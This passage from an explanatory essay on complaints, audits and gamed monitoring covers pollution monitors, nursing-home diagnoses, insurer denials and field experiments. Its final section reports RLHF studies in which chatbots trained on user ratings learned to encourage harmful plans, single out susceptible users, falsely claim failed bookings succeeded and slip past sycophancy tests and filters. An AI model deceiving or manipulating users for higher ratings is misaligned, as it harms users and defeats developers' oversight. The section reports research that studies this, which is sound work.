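Zou attributes the difference to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods when a city is more likely to break the federal standard. Cities also issue more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments help coordinate the cuts. According to an American Economic Association summary, the counties with the largest gaps tend to have wood product manufacturing and mining.

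Polluters may be cutting emissions on monitored days without making up for the cuts on other days. Suppose an area would have 12 units of pollution every day if nobody measured it, and cuts this to 9 on the one day in six that is monitored. The monitor records a fall of 3 units, but the six-day average falls only from 12 to 11.5. Monitoring has reduced pollution slightly, and the official figures overstate the reduction sixfold. If a factory instead postpones its dirtiest work and emits the missing 3 units the next day, the monitor still records 9, but the average stays at 12. Zou's description fits the first case better.

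This is strong evidence of a deliberate response to inspection rather than to complaints, since monitors take samples whether or not anyone complains. Agents can therefore evade police-patrol oversight in the same way as fire-alarm oversight if they know when inspections will happen. Unannounced sampling dates would remove most of the opportunity.

Polluters can also time their emissions to the wind. *Disguised Pollution* reports that coal-fired power plants in the United States emit more when the wind carries their smoke away from monitors. A one-standard-deviation increase in favourable wind goes with 0.8% more sulphur dioxide (172 pounds) and 0.4% more nitrogen oxides (54 pounds). The plants do not burn more fuel at these times, so they are probably switching off pollution controls. The effect is larger in counties that already fail the federal air standards, where another high reading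 matters more. The average effect is small, but plants cannot choose the wind, so the result is hard to explain unless they are responding to the monitors.

Local agencies that run air pollution monitors can also turn them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States to see whether they tended to stop working when forecasts predicted bad air. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. The agencies are in a similar position to the Chinese petition officials who chose which of their own cases to publish. The statistical pattern doesn't prove that anyone shut off a monitor deliberately, since equipment could also fail in the weather that causes bad air. Mu and colleagues consider filling the gaps with satellite measurements or estimates from other monitors, so that agencies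 would gain less from a shutdown.

### Care that pleases now and harms later

Some harm draws no complaint at first because it appears only later. An unnecessary drug may please a patient now and cause a side effect a year later, which the patient may never connect with the visit when it was prescribed. If patient ratings affect income, prescribers have more reason to give such drugs. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, offers hospitals more money for higher scores on a standard patient survey, according to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*.

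Fenton and colleagues reported in 2012 that patient satisfaction and good health do not always go together. According to the review *Elements of patient satisfaction*, they found that more satisfied patients were less likely to visit an emergency department over a year. But the most satisfied patients were more likely to be admitted to hospital, had higher health care spending overall and on prescriptions, and were more likely to die.

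This could be because doctors were pleasing patients at the expense of their health, or because some seriously ill people get a lot of care, appreciate it, and die sooner because of their illness. Statistical controls for health can only partly separate the two explanations.

A national survey of 10,157 adults in 2010 and 2011 complicates the second explanation. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* found that people in better physical and mental health were more satisfied, so satisfied patients are not generally the sicker ones. Higher spending was also associated with higher satisfaction, but the survey doesn't show whether the extra spending helped anyone.

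Other studies have linked patient satisfaction to better results. Boulding and colleagues, whose study is also covered in *Elements of patient satisfaction*, found that patients who were satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days. Tsai and colleagues, cited in the *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, found that Medicare paid an average of $2,698 less over 30 days for major surgery at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores, mainly because of savings on care after the hospital stay and fewer readmissions.

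Both sets of results could be right. A badly planned discharge causes trouble within weeks, and the patient can easily see who was responsible, so a rating should reflect it. The harm from years of unnecessary prescriptions would not show up within 30 days. A hospital can also get high scores for good nursing while some of its doctors get theirs by prescribing freely.

These studies compare patients' satisfaction with their later outcomes and do not observe doctors' intentions, so they do not show that doctors changed their treatment to avoid bad ratings. At most, they show that a patient's satisfaction is weak evidence that the patient came to no harm. Better evidence of shifted harm would come from following the same doctors before and after their pay began to depend on ratings, with a comparison group whose pay did not change.

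### Diagnoses that took residents out of the count

Many nursing-home residents with dementia cannot look back on their care and complain about it, as a patient who recovers from an operation can. They depend on relatives to complain for them, and those relatives see only part of their care.

Antipsychotic drugs treat schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders. They can also sedate people, and some nursing homes have used them to control residents with dementia, although the drugs increase these patients' risk of death. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, therefore tracks the share of each home's residents who receive antipsychotics. This measure counts towards the star rating that CMS publishes for the home, but it excludes residents diagnosed with schizophrenia.

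Suppose a home has 100 residents and gives antipsychotics to 80 of them. If staff record a diagnosis of schizophrenia for 79 of the 80, the measure covers only the other 21 residents, one of whom takes the drugs. The home's figure falls from 80% to about 5%, though no resident's medication has changed.

Something very similar happened at a real home, according to *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services on CMS inspections of 40 homes. The home's reported figure dropped from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added schizophrenia diagnoses to residents' records.

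Staff at several homes were open about their reasons. One director of nursing told inspectors that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures". At another home, a nurse practitioner added diagnoses to dozens of records in one day. Some homes sent CMS "corrections" to accurate assessments. At two homes, company officials told staff to use the diagnosis for residents with any of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy, alcoholism and coma. Some employees objected, but at one home the director of nursing refused to sign off on assessments until they added the diagnosis.

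The admissions make this the clearest case of deliberate evasion, although the homes removed residents from the statistics rather than moving the harm elsewhere. Some of those residents then received worse care. They missed treatment for dementia, and staff sometimes attributed an infection or other acute illness to schizophrenia before assessing it properly.

Most of the pressure came from the published score, and some from inspection. One medical director admitted changing diagnoses so that inspectors would not cite the home. Others wanted to satisfy the pharmacists who must review every resident's drugs each month. Complaints seem to have had little influence, but the homes made them less likely by not telling families about the new diagnoses. One relative who had gone to all of a resident's medical appointments had never heard of his diagnosis.

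The 40 inspections cannot show how common this was, because HHS OIG chose them deliberately and they do not represent all homes. National data suggest that the problem was not limited to a few homes. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses to Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs* found that nearly a third of the residents reported by homes as having schizophrenia had no Medicare claims for that diagnosis. According to ECRI's *OIG* (2022), a news item by a patient-safety organisation, the inspector general also found that unsupported diagnoses increased by 194% between 2015 and 2019. An unsupported diagnosis may still be correct, but a real increase of that size would be surprising because schizophrenia rarely begins in old age.

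The industry disputes this account. An article by Connole in a trade newsletter quotes a defender of the industry who blames "some bad apples". The article also cites March 2026 data showing that audits of dementia care or schizophrenia diagnoses affected the quality ratings of fewer than 1% of the country's 15,000 nursing homes. But only homes that CMS audited could be counted, so the figure is a minimum.

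### Denials that few people appeal

When an insurer refuses to pay for care, the patient usually knows about it and can appeal. Complaints are missing here because patients who know about the refusal decide not to report it.

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to traditional Medicare. Nearly all their members need the insurer's advance approval for some services, most often expensive ones such as hospital stays. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals fully or partly succeeded.

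That works out to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Another 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. If those were wrong as often as the ones people appealed, 2.9 million of them were mistakes. The real number is probably lower, because people with a strong case have more reason to appeal. KFF also notes that some successful appeals may only have supplied paperwork missing from the original request. But if only one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong, that would still be about 360,000 mistakes, nearly as many as were reversed on appeal.

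Appeals are also rare in traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for only a few services. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of its denials. This suggests that many denials would go unappealed whatever the insurer did, since appealing takes effort and the patients are often ill. Traditional Medicare reverses a far smaller share of decisions on appeal than private insurers do, 28.7% in 2022. Its original decisions may be better, but it also reviews different services, many of them chosen because of suspected overuse.

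An insurer's denial rate is a poor guide to how often its members are refused. KFF reports the figures in the first two columns below for 2024, and the last column is their product.

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth Group | 1.0 | 12.8% | About 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | About 13 |
| Elevance Health | 3.0 | 4.2% | About 13 |
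| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | About 36 |

UnitedHealth denied the largest share of requests, but it issued about as many denials per member as Humana or Elevance. An insurer judged on the share of requests it denies could lower that share by requiring approval for routine services and then granting it. These figures contain no evidence that any insurer has done so.

If insurers were shifting denials toward people who are unlikely to appeal, those people would be denied more often than others with equally valid requests. The public data can't show this, because insurers report only totals for each contract, not figures by service or plan. CMS is testing more detailed data collection and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

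### What the lawsuits allege

Two lawsuits claim that insurers knowingly relied on patients not appealing. Both concern nH Predict, a program from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with a database of about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), written by a critic of the industry, reports the plaintiffs' allegation that UnitedHealth knew patients won about 90% of their appeals against denials involving the program, but that only about 0.2% of patients ever appealed. JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights* reports that the plaintiffs in a similar case against Humana allege that it uses the program because it knows how few people will appeal.

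UnitedHealth denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Even if the 90% figure is correct, it covers only denials that patients challenged, so it is not the program's error rate, although people often quote it as one. The 0.2% figure is far below the 11.5% that KFF found for Medicare Advantage denials in general, but the two may not measure the same thing.

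Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's estimate, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that is accurate, employees had a reason to follow the program whether or not any patient was likely to appeal.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has dismissed most of the claims in the UnitedHealth case. The remaining ones are about contracts, according to the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and the plaintiffs say the company used artificial intelligence instead. The March 2026 order left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all. It also cites a 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate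 for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase alone doesn't show that nH Predict caused it, or that the extra denials were wrong.

The same order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's purpose, the savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff. If anyone at the company treated a low appeal rate as an advantage, documents like these might show it.

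Neither case has gone to trial. In the UnitedHealth case, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients as a class, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court has since extended one deadline and asked for proposals on the others, so the dates may slip (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

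In the Humana case, a Kentucky judge allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and bad faith to go ahead in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 15 October 2026 for the request to represent a class, and written arguments on that request continue until April 2027.

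The appeal figures show that complaints miss many denials, but the claim that insurers exploited this on purpose is still unproven. A verdict in the Minnesota case might not settle it, because the plaintiffs could win by proving that a program made decisions UnitedHealth had promised to leave to physicians, without proving that anyone at the company had thought about how few patients would appeal.

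## Field experiments on complaints and audits

Records and court documents rarely show what a complaint changes. In a field experiment, researchers choose at random who will face complaints or audits, so any later difference between the groups is likely due to either the complaints or audits or chance. Researchers have run such experiments on road building in Indonesia, factory pollution in China and harassment in Bangladeshi garment factories.

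### Audits of village roads in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than the average village's annual budget. In each village, an elected team bought the sand, rocks and gravel, hired the workers, and explained its spending at three public meetings. A team could steal by billing for materials that never arrived or claiming wages for people who had worked unpaid.

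A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken raised the chance to 100% for 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, and announced the change before building began. The auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, but the findings could shame an official or make a village head lose the next election.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten small holes at random points in each finished road and worked out how much material it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Olken compared the resulting estimate of the road's cost with the amount the village claimed to have spent, and called the difference missing expenditure. Some sand always blows off the trucks, so the research team built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft. The measure of missing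 expenditure did not depend on villagers' complaints or on the auditors' findings.

In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with one. Using several estimation methods, Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, although one estimate for the roads alone was 4.8 points and not statistically significant. Villages that auditors had visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their audit, so the threat of an audit alone seems to have been enough. The audits did not improve inexpensive aspects of road quality, such as the shape of the stones, which suggests that the teams were stealing less and had not simply become better builders.

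Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in the audited villages. Auditors found faults in 90% of them, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and would not have supported a prosecution. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, reducing missing spending to an estimated 6%. Olken calculates that an audit cost about $335 and prevented about $468 of theft.

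The auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but did not check who had worked on it. Relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to have a household member in paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. For relatives of the project's head, the difference was about 14 points. These are large increases, since only 30% of all households had such work.

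Officials may have replaced theft with favours that the auditors would not notice. Or officials worried about the audit may have hired people they trusted to work hard. Olken leans towards favouritism, because the audits did not bring more work to villagers with many other social ties, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but he considers this evidence only suggestive.

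### More villagers at the meetings

Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor projects in place of auditors. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head usually decides who gets one. In about a third of the villages, chosen at random, the researchers had 300 or 500 invitations distributed before each meeting. In another third, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form, which villagers could return to a sealed box. A researcher then read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

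The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, nearly all of them ordinary villagers. Where comment forms were used, villagers completed and returned about 140 per meeting, and their responses were slightly more positive than negative on average. The forms made meetings more likely to take serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, but very few meetings did so. Neither approach had a clear effect on total missing spending, with estimated reductions of between 1.5 and 3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

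The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which mattered more because unskilled labour was only about a fifth of road spending. Even a 22-point fall in missing wages would reduce total missing spending by only about 4 points.

Olken argues that workers had a personal reason to check the wages. A worker who discovers that the team billed for his unpaid work can demand the money. If he exposes a shortage of gravel, he gets only a slightly better road, which he shares with the whole village, so he may prefer to let someone else complain. Consistent with this, the invitations reduced missing wages less where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend. Villagers do not seem to have known more about the wages than about the materials, since their suspicions of corruption were somewhat correlated with inflated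 material prices and almost uncorrelated with missing wages.

The comment forms seem to have worked only when schoolchildren took them home. Missing spending then fell by an estimated 5 to 9 points, although not all of the estimates were statistically significant. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads handed out the forms. Those forms came back with more favourable answers, even though more money was missing in those villages. Olken infers that the heads had given the forms to people who already supported the project. If an organisation lets its own staff choose whom to ask for feedback, they may likewise choose people who already support their work.

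### Public complaints about polluters

The villagers in Java had no easy way to tell how much gravel was missing. In China, automatic meters measure emissions at 24,620 large industrial plants, and the government publishes the readings every hour. Yet more than a third of these plants broke an emission limit in 2019. Local regulators could see the violations, but local politicians often pressed them not to slow economic growth.

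Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, tested whether complaints would make a difference by randomly assigning every metered plant to a public, private or control group. From May to December 2020, students checked the readings each day for genuine violations. When a plant in the public group had a violation, a volunteer posted a complaint on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. When a plant in the private group had one, a volunteer complained to the regulator or the firm through a channel that nobody else could see. Nobody in the experiment complained about plants in the control group. The volunteers made 2,941 complaints in total.

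| Outcome, compared with the control group | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Down 24% | Down 62% |
| Sulphur dioxide concentration in emissions | No clear change | Down 12.2% |
| Chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution | No clear change | Down 3.7% |

This experiment is the strongest available evidence that complaints can reduce harm itself, because it assigned complaints to plants at random and meters recorded emissions whether or not anyone complained. Pollution fell even though regulators formally answered fewer than half of the complaints. By contrast, the Chinese petition offices described earlier answered most petitions but solved far fewer of the problems.

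When the researchers accompanied inspectors, they saw that almost all large plants already owned the equipment they needed to meet the limits but sometimes switched it off to save energy. Emissions from plants in the public group were more often below 40% of the limit, rather than just under it, as would happen if the plants had switched the equipment back on. Nearly all the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the weeks before the experiment.

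The firms could also have tampered with the meters. Buntaine and colleagues checked for long gaps in the data and suspiciously low readings, and found that neither was more common among plants that faced complaints. City air monitors, which the firms do not control, also recorded about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in cities where more of the plants could draw complaints. That difference is only weakly significant, but tampering with the plants' own meters could not have produced it.

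### Why publicity mattered

Regulators already had the meter readings on emissions, so they learned from a complaint only that someone minded. A complaint posted on Weibo also let the public see this. Regulators told the researchers that a protest over pollution could end a career.

To test the effect of publicity, Buntaine and colleagues paid a company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, again chosen at random. The other posts received fewer than one on average. Regulators replied to about 22% of the promoted posts and 15.5% of the others. They were also over 60% more likely to show that they had inspected the plant when a post was promoted. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from economic growth to preventing unrest.

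There was little support for other explanations. Public complaints did not lead other citizens to complain more. In some private messages, the volunteers threatened to take the matter to a higher level of government, but this did not make regulators respond more. A public post alerts the firm as well as the regulator, but contacting both privately worked no better than contacting one.

The regulators were therefore trying to avoid trouble, much like the officials in Prendergast's model. But when an angry citizen complains about a real violation, satisfying the citizen makes the air cleaner. The same pressure would be less welcome if the complaint were wrong. The experiment cannot show how regulators would react to a wrong complaint, because the students had discarded more than half of the violations in the raw data as false readings before anyone complained.

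### Plants that drew no complaints

Complaints could also make regulators neglect plants that nobody complains about. If inspectors have limited time, pollution might fall at one plant and rise at another, with no overall benefit.

Buntaine and colleagues tested whether complaints pulled inspectors away from other plants by varying the share of plants that could draw complaints. Cities were randomly assigned a share of either 95% or 70%. If complaints diverted inspectors, control plants should have done worse in the 95% cities, but their violations were about as common in both sets of cities. One measure of their emissions was slightly higher in the 95% cities and the other slightly lower, and neither difference was close to statistically significant. Plants that could draw complaints had about 20% fewer violations in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities, though this difference was only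 weakly significant. More complaints may have made firms more careful in general.

The evidence is reassuring but incomplete. In the 95% cities, only one plant in twenty was in the control group, so the estimates for control plants there are imprecise. There were also no cities without complaints, so if complaints in the 70% cities had already drawn inspectors away from control plants, a comparison with the 95% cities could miss it.

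### Asking garment workers about harassment

No instrument detects harassment, so a company may learn that a supervisor threatens or touches workers only if someone reports it, and the person best placed to report it has the most to fear. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested ways to make reporting safer at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose managers wanted to know how workers were being treated.

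Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers from two factories and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For about half of the workers, chosen at random, the survey system recorded the answers as given. For the others, it used the random recording described earlier, which changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewers explained this beforehand. The researchers then corrected the totals for the changed answers.

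The analysis covers about 2,140 workers, because Boudreau and colleagues dropped all the interviews by one interviewer who had not followed the recording procedure.

| Supervisor's behaviour | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with random recording | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

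The relative increases differ mainly because the starting rates differ. In each row, the method led about one more worker in 22 to report the behaviour. Reports of threats increased more among men than among women, although women made up 81% of the sample.

Boudreau and colleagues tried two other ways to reassure workers. Some interviewers first chatted with workers about family and hobbies to build trust. In other interviews, they left out questions about the worker's production team and supervisor, so that a leaked answer would be harder to trace. Neither change clearly increased reporting overall. The chatting may have encouraged women to report sexual harassment and discouraged men, possibly because all the interviewers were women, but the difference between the sexes could be due to chance. Leaving out the team questions may have increased reports of physical harassment by about 3 points,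 but it also prevented the researchers from working out how many supervisors were responsible. Some evidence suggests that both changes help more when combined with random recording.

The company would have learned of much less harassment through its own complaint channels. Some of the workers who reported harassment when asked directly said they had already complained inside the company. Using these answers, Boudreau and colleagues calculate that the company would have heard about threats from 3.7% of workers, physical harassment from 1.0% and sexual harassment from 1.9%. With random recording, the estimates across the whole survey were 13.5%, 5.7% and 7.7%. Internal complaints would have revealed between a sixth and just over a quarter of what workers were willing to report under better protection.

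### Why more reports may not mean more truth

Nobody observed the harassment independently, so the higher figures are more accurate only if the additional reports are true. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers do not invent harassment, partly because victims face so much stigma. They also looked for signs of false accusations by workers who might want a supervisor's job. The factories usually require supervisors to have eight years of schooling, but workers with that much schooling did not consistently account for the increase in reports. This makes that motive for lying less likely, but it cannot confirm any particular report.

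Another possibility is that the procedure confused people. About 9% of workers in the random-recording group gave a wrong answer to at least one of two questions about how it worked. When the researchers counted all these workers as having answered "no" to the harassment questions, the increases shrank only slightly, to between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

Workers may also have responded to the interviewer's assurance that the system made it safe to report a problem more than to the randomness itself. But interviewers also asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, and workers in the random-recording group were no more likely to say yes. If the assurance had simply made them more trusting, they should have said yes more often to this question too. Boudreau and colleagues accept that this does not settle the question and suggest a trial with the same wording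 in which the system records only one response in a hundred as an automatic "yes".

*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) describes an ongoing follow-up trial that compares higher and lower rates of random recording and tests which rate workers prefer. In January 2026, the main outcomes listed in the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of economics experiments, changed from harassment to "reports of" harassment. The new wording is more accurate because a survey alone cannot measure harassment itself. The research organisation dRi has also used random recording in surveys that evaluate anti-harassment training in Bangladeshi garment factories.

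Boudreau and colleagues (2023) estimate that 40% of production teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but that only 8% of those teams had a second. They conclude that victims are often isolated, and that a company that waits for two accusations would miss most cases. This conclusion needs particular caution because the calculation covers only about seven workers per team, and the average team had 53. If 7.7% of a full team would report sexual harassment under the same protection, that is about four people. Many victims may therefore have colleagues with the same experience whom the survey did not reach. Waiting for a second accusation could still fail, because those colleagues would also have to come forward.

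### Time to adapt

None of the experiments lasted long enough to show what happens once everyone has learned how the new system works.

| Experiment | What researchers measured without relying on complaints | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Village roads | Materials, prices and wages | One building project, less than a year |
| Polluting plants | Hourly emissions and city air | About eight months |
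| Garment factories | Nothing about the harassment itself | None, since workers described the past year |

Officials in Java had time to give jobs to their relatives, but little opportunity to build a relationship with the auditors. Olken warns that villages might learn to bribe auditors who returned every year, and suggests rotating auditors or combining fewer audits with heavier penalties.

In China, the effect of public complaints grew over the first weeks, then levelled off, and showed no sign of fading by the end of the year. But volunteers posted publicly about only a seventh of the plants. Regulators might stop paying attention if every violation produced a post, or if they learned that some of the likes came from a company.

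The Bangladeshi supervisors had nothing to adapt to, because the company received only overall results and punished nobody. That may change, since the company's longer-term goal, according to Heath's slides on *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, is to collect continuous feedback and tie it to managers' incentives. Supervisors would then have a stronger reason to intimidate workers, and some workers would have a reason to make false accusations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advised getting people to report first and raising enforcement later, and this experiment tested only the first step.

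Random recording also limits what a company can do with an individual complaint. In a VoxDev summary of the research, *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), Boudreau and colleagues suggest that a recorded complaint could justify sending a manager to training, but that dismissal would require further investigation.

### Who does the complaining

Olken found that villagers' participation achieved little, while Buntaine and colleagues found that complaints achieved a lot. One likely reason is that the Chinese volunteers did work that the Javanese villagers had to do themselves. Someone else had already measured the harm, students had checked it, and a volunteer could file a complaint in under five minutes. Residents didn't have to confront a neighbour or decide whether a cleaner river was worth the trouble.

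During the same eight months, other Chinese citizens made 271,859 complaints about pollution, but only 5,478 were explicitly about violations by the metered plants. Most of the rest were about bad smells or dirty water near people's homes and named no particular plant. The experiment shows what accurate complaints about randomly chosen polluters can achieve, but a government that waits for residents to complain will hear mostly about pollution they can see or smell, and may hear nothing about a plant whose emissions are invisible.

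## Training experiments with language models

Researchers can train copies of the same language model on different feedback and compare the results. This is close to rerunning an official's career under different complaint rules, which nobody can do. Researchers can also read all of a model's output, including steps that its users never see.

### How ratings train a model

Developers usually begin by asking people to rate a model's answers. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, because training requires far more ratings than people could give. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

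*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three standards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): whether an answer is right, whether a person in a hurry thinks it is right, and whether the reward model predicts that people will approve of it. Training rewards the model only according to that prediction. A model can therefore raise its score by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that people overlook.

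Companies can also train language models on ratings from their own users, who give a thumbs up or thumbs down for free. A paid rater usually has no stake in the answer, but a user may want something from the model, like the client in Prendergast's model who wants a benefit. Users also reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a language model can learn to treat them differently depending on how they are likely to rate it.

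### Chatbots that learned from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran an early demonstration on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. They set up four services. A therapy chatbot talked to people tempted by things like gambling, drugs or theft. A booking assistant reserved flights, hotels, restaurant tables and event tickets. An advice chatbot talked to people wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. A political chatbot answered questions from people with strong views.

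Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, Williams and colleagues treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on both, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

The original model almost never behaved harmfully, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds, it behaved harmfully in all four services. The therapy chatbot encouraged users to do what they were tempted to do. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about selling medicine from work, it called the plan clever and told her how to avoid getting caught. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and the political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme opinions.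 Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour.

This resembles capitulation, since the chatbots gave people what they wanted and the original model would usually have refused. But it is unclear whether a trained chatbot still has any judgement of its own to act against.

### The booking assistant

Whenever the booking assistant tried to make a reservation, the booking system returned an error. Users could not see the system, so they knew only what the assistant told them. They tended to give bad ratings when it reported the error.

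The assistant learned three ways to avoid admitting that a booking had failed. Sometimes it told the user that the booking had gone through (concealment). Sometimes it cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather (disengagement). At other times it asked for more details, as if it had not yet tried to book (delay). The lie also depends on delay, because the user rates the conversation before finding out at the airport that they have no ticket.

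Lang and colleagues' model of raters who see only part of the work predicts this kind of behaviour, and a real language model learned it in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The behaviour also carried over to another task. A model trained only to give advice lied consistently about bookings when it was tried as a booking assistant.

However, the system in this set-up failed every time, so the assistant could not earn a good rating by doing the task well. The error message also included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, which may have made it easier for the assistant to learn to steer users away. An assistant that could retry successfully would have had less to gain from lying.

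### Two users in a hundred

Many people value hard truths, so not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into two groups. Susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and rated encouragement highly. The others could make their own decisions and preferred sound advice. The chatbot received notes on each user's history and character.

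Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. As a hypothetical example, suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while the others rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 7. The chatbot then earns the highest ratings by encouraging only the susceptible users.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating from 98 ordinary and 2 susceptible users |
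|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 6.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 7.04 |

Singling out susceptible users gives the highest average rating, but only by 0.1, which a developer would hardly notice. Training can still reinforce this behavior because it selects the highest-rated conversations, and a 9 from a susceptible user ranks above the 7s.

The chatbot also learned to identify susceptible users without notes describing them as gullible. Williams and colleagues tried other cues in a population where half of the users were susceptible. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to tell them apart by this preference faster than it had from the notes, perhaps because the original model is especially careful with users described as gullible. In another version, both groups opened the conversation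 identically, so the chatbot had to judge from what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and, by mistake, in 20% of conversations with the others, who would have preferred sound advice.

### Tests and remedies that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two standard tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The scores often barely differed from the original model's, even when every user in training was susceptible. When only 2% were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Tests like these can miss the harmful behaviour because they don't include the cues that set it off, which are signs that a user is susceptible.

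One possible remedy, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the test scores, so a developer who relied on the tests would have become more confident in a chatbot that was about as harmful as before.

Williams and colleagues also tried having a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This filter often reduced harm, but none of the several versions they tested worked best in every service. In the therapy and political services, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbots still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it let through.

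The filter also stopped the booking assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as deception. The filter had access to the failed booking, and its instructions counted hiding an error from the user as deception. The audited village officials in Java may have made a similar switch, from theft to favouritism.

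### How far simulated users can be trusted

Williams and colleagues chose the simulated users' weaknesses, and in most of the services the ratings came from the same Llama model that the chatbot was trained from. In the advice service, users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiment therefore cannot show how often chatbots with real users would learn to behave this way.

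The study by Williams and colleagues shows that a model trained on user ratings can learn to manipulate and deceive without demonstrations, as long as some users reward this behavior. They argue that only a small minority of real users would have to rate conversations as the simulated users did for this to happen. The 2% result supports this argument but does not establish that such a minority exists or how it would behave.

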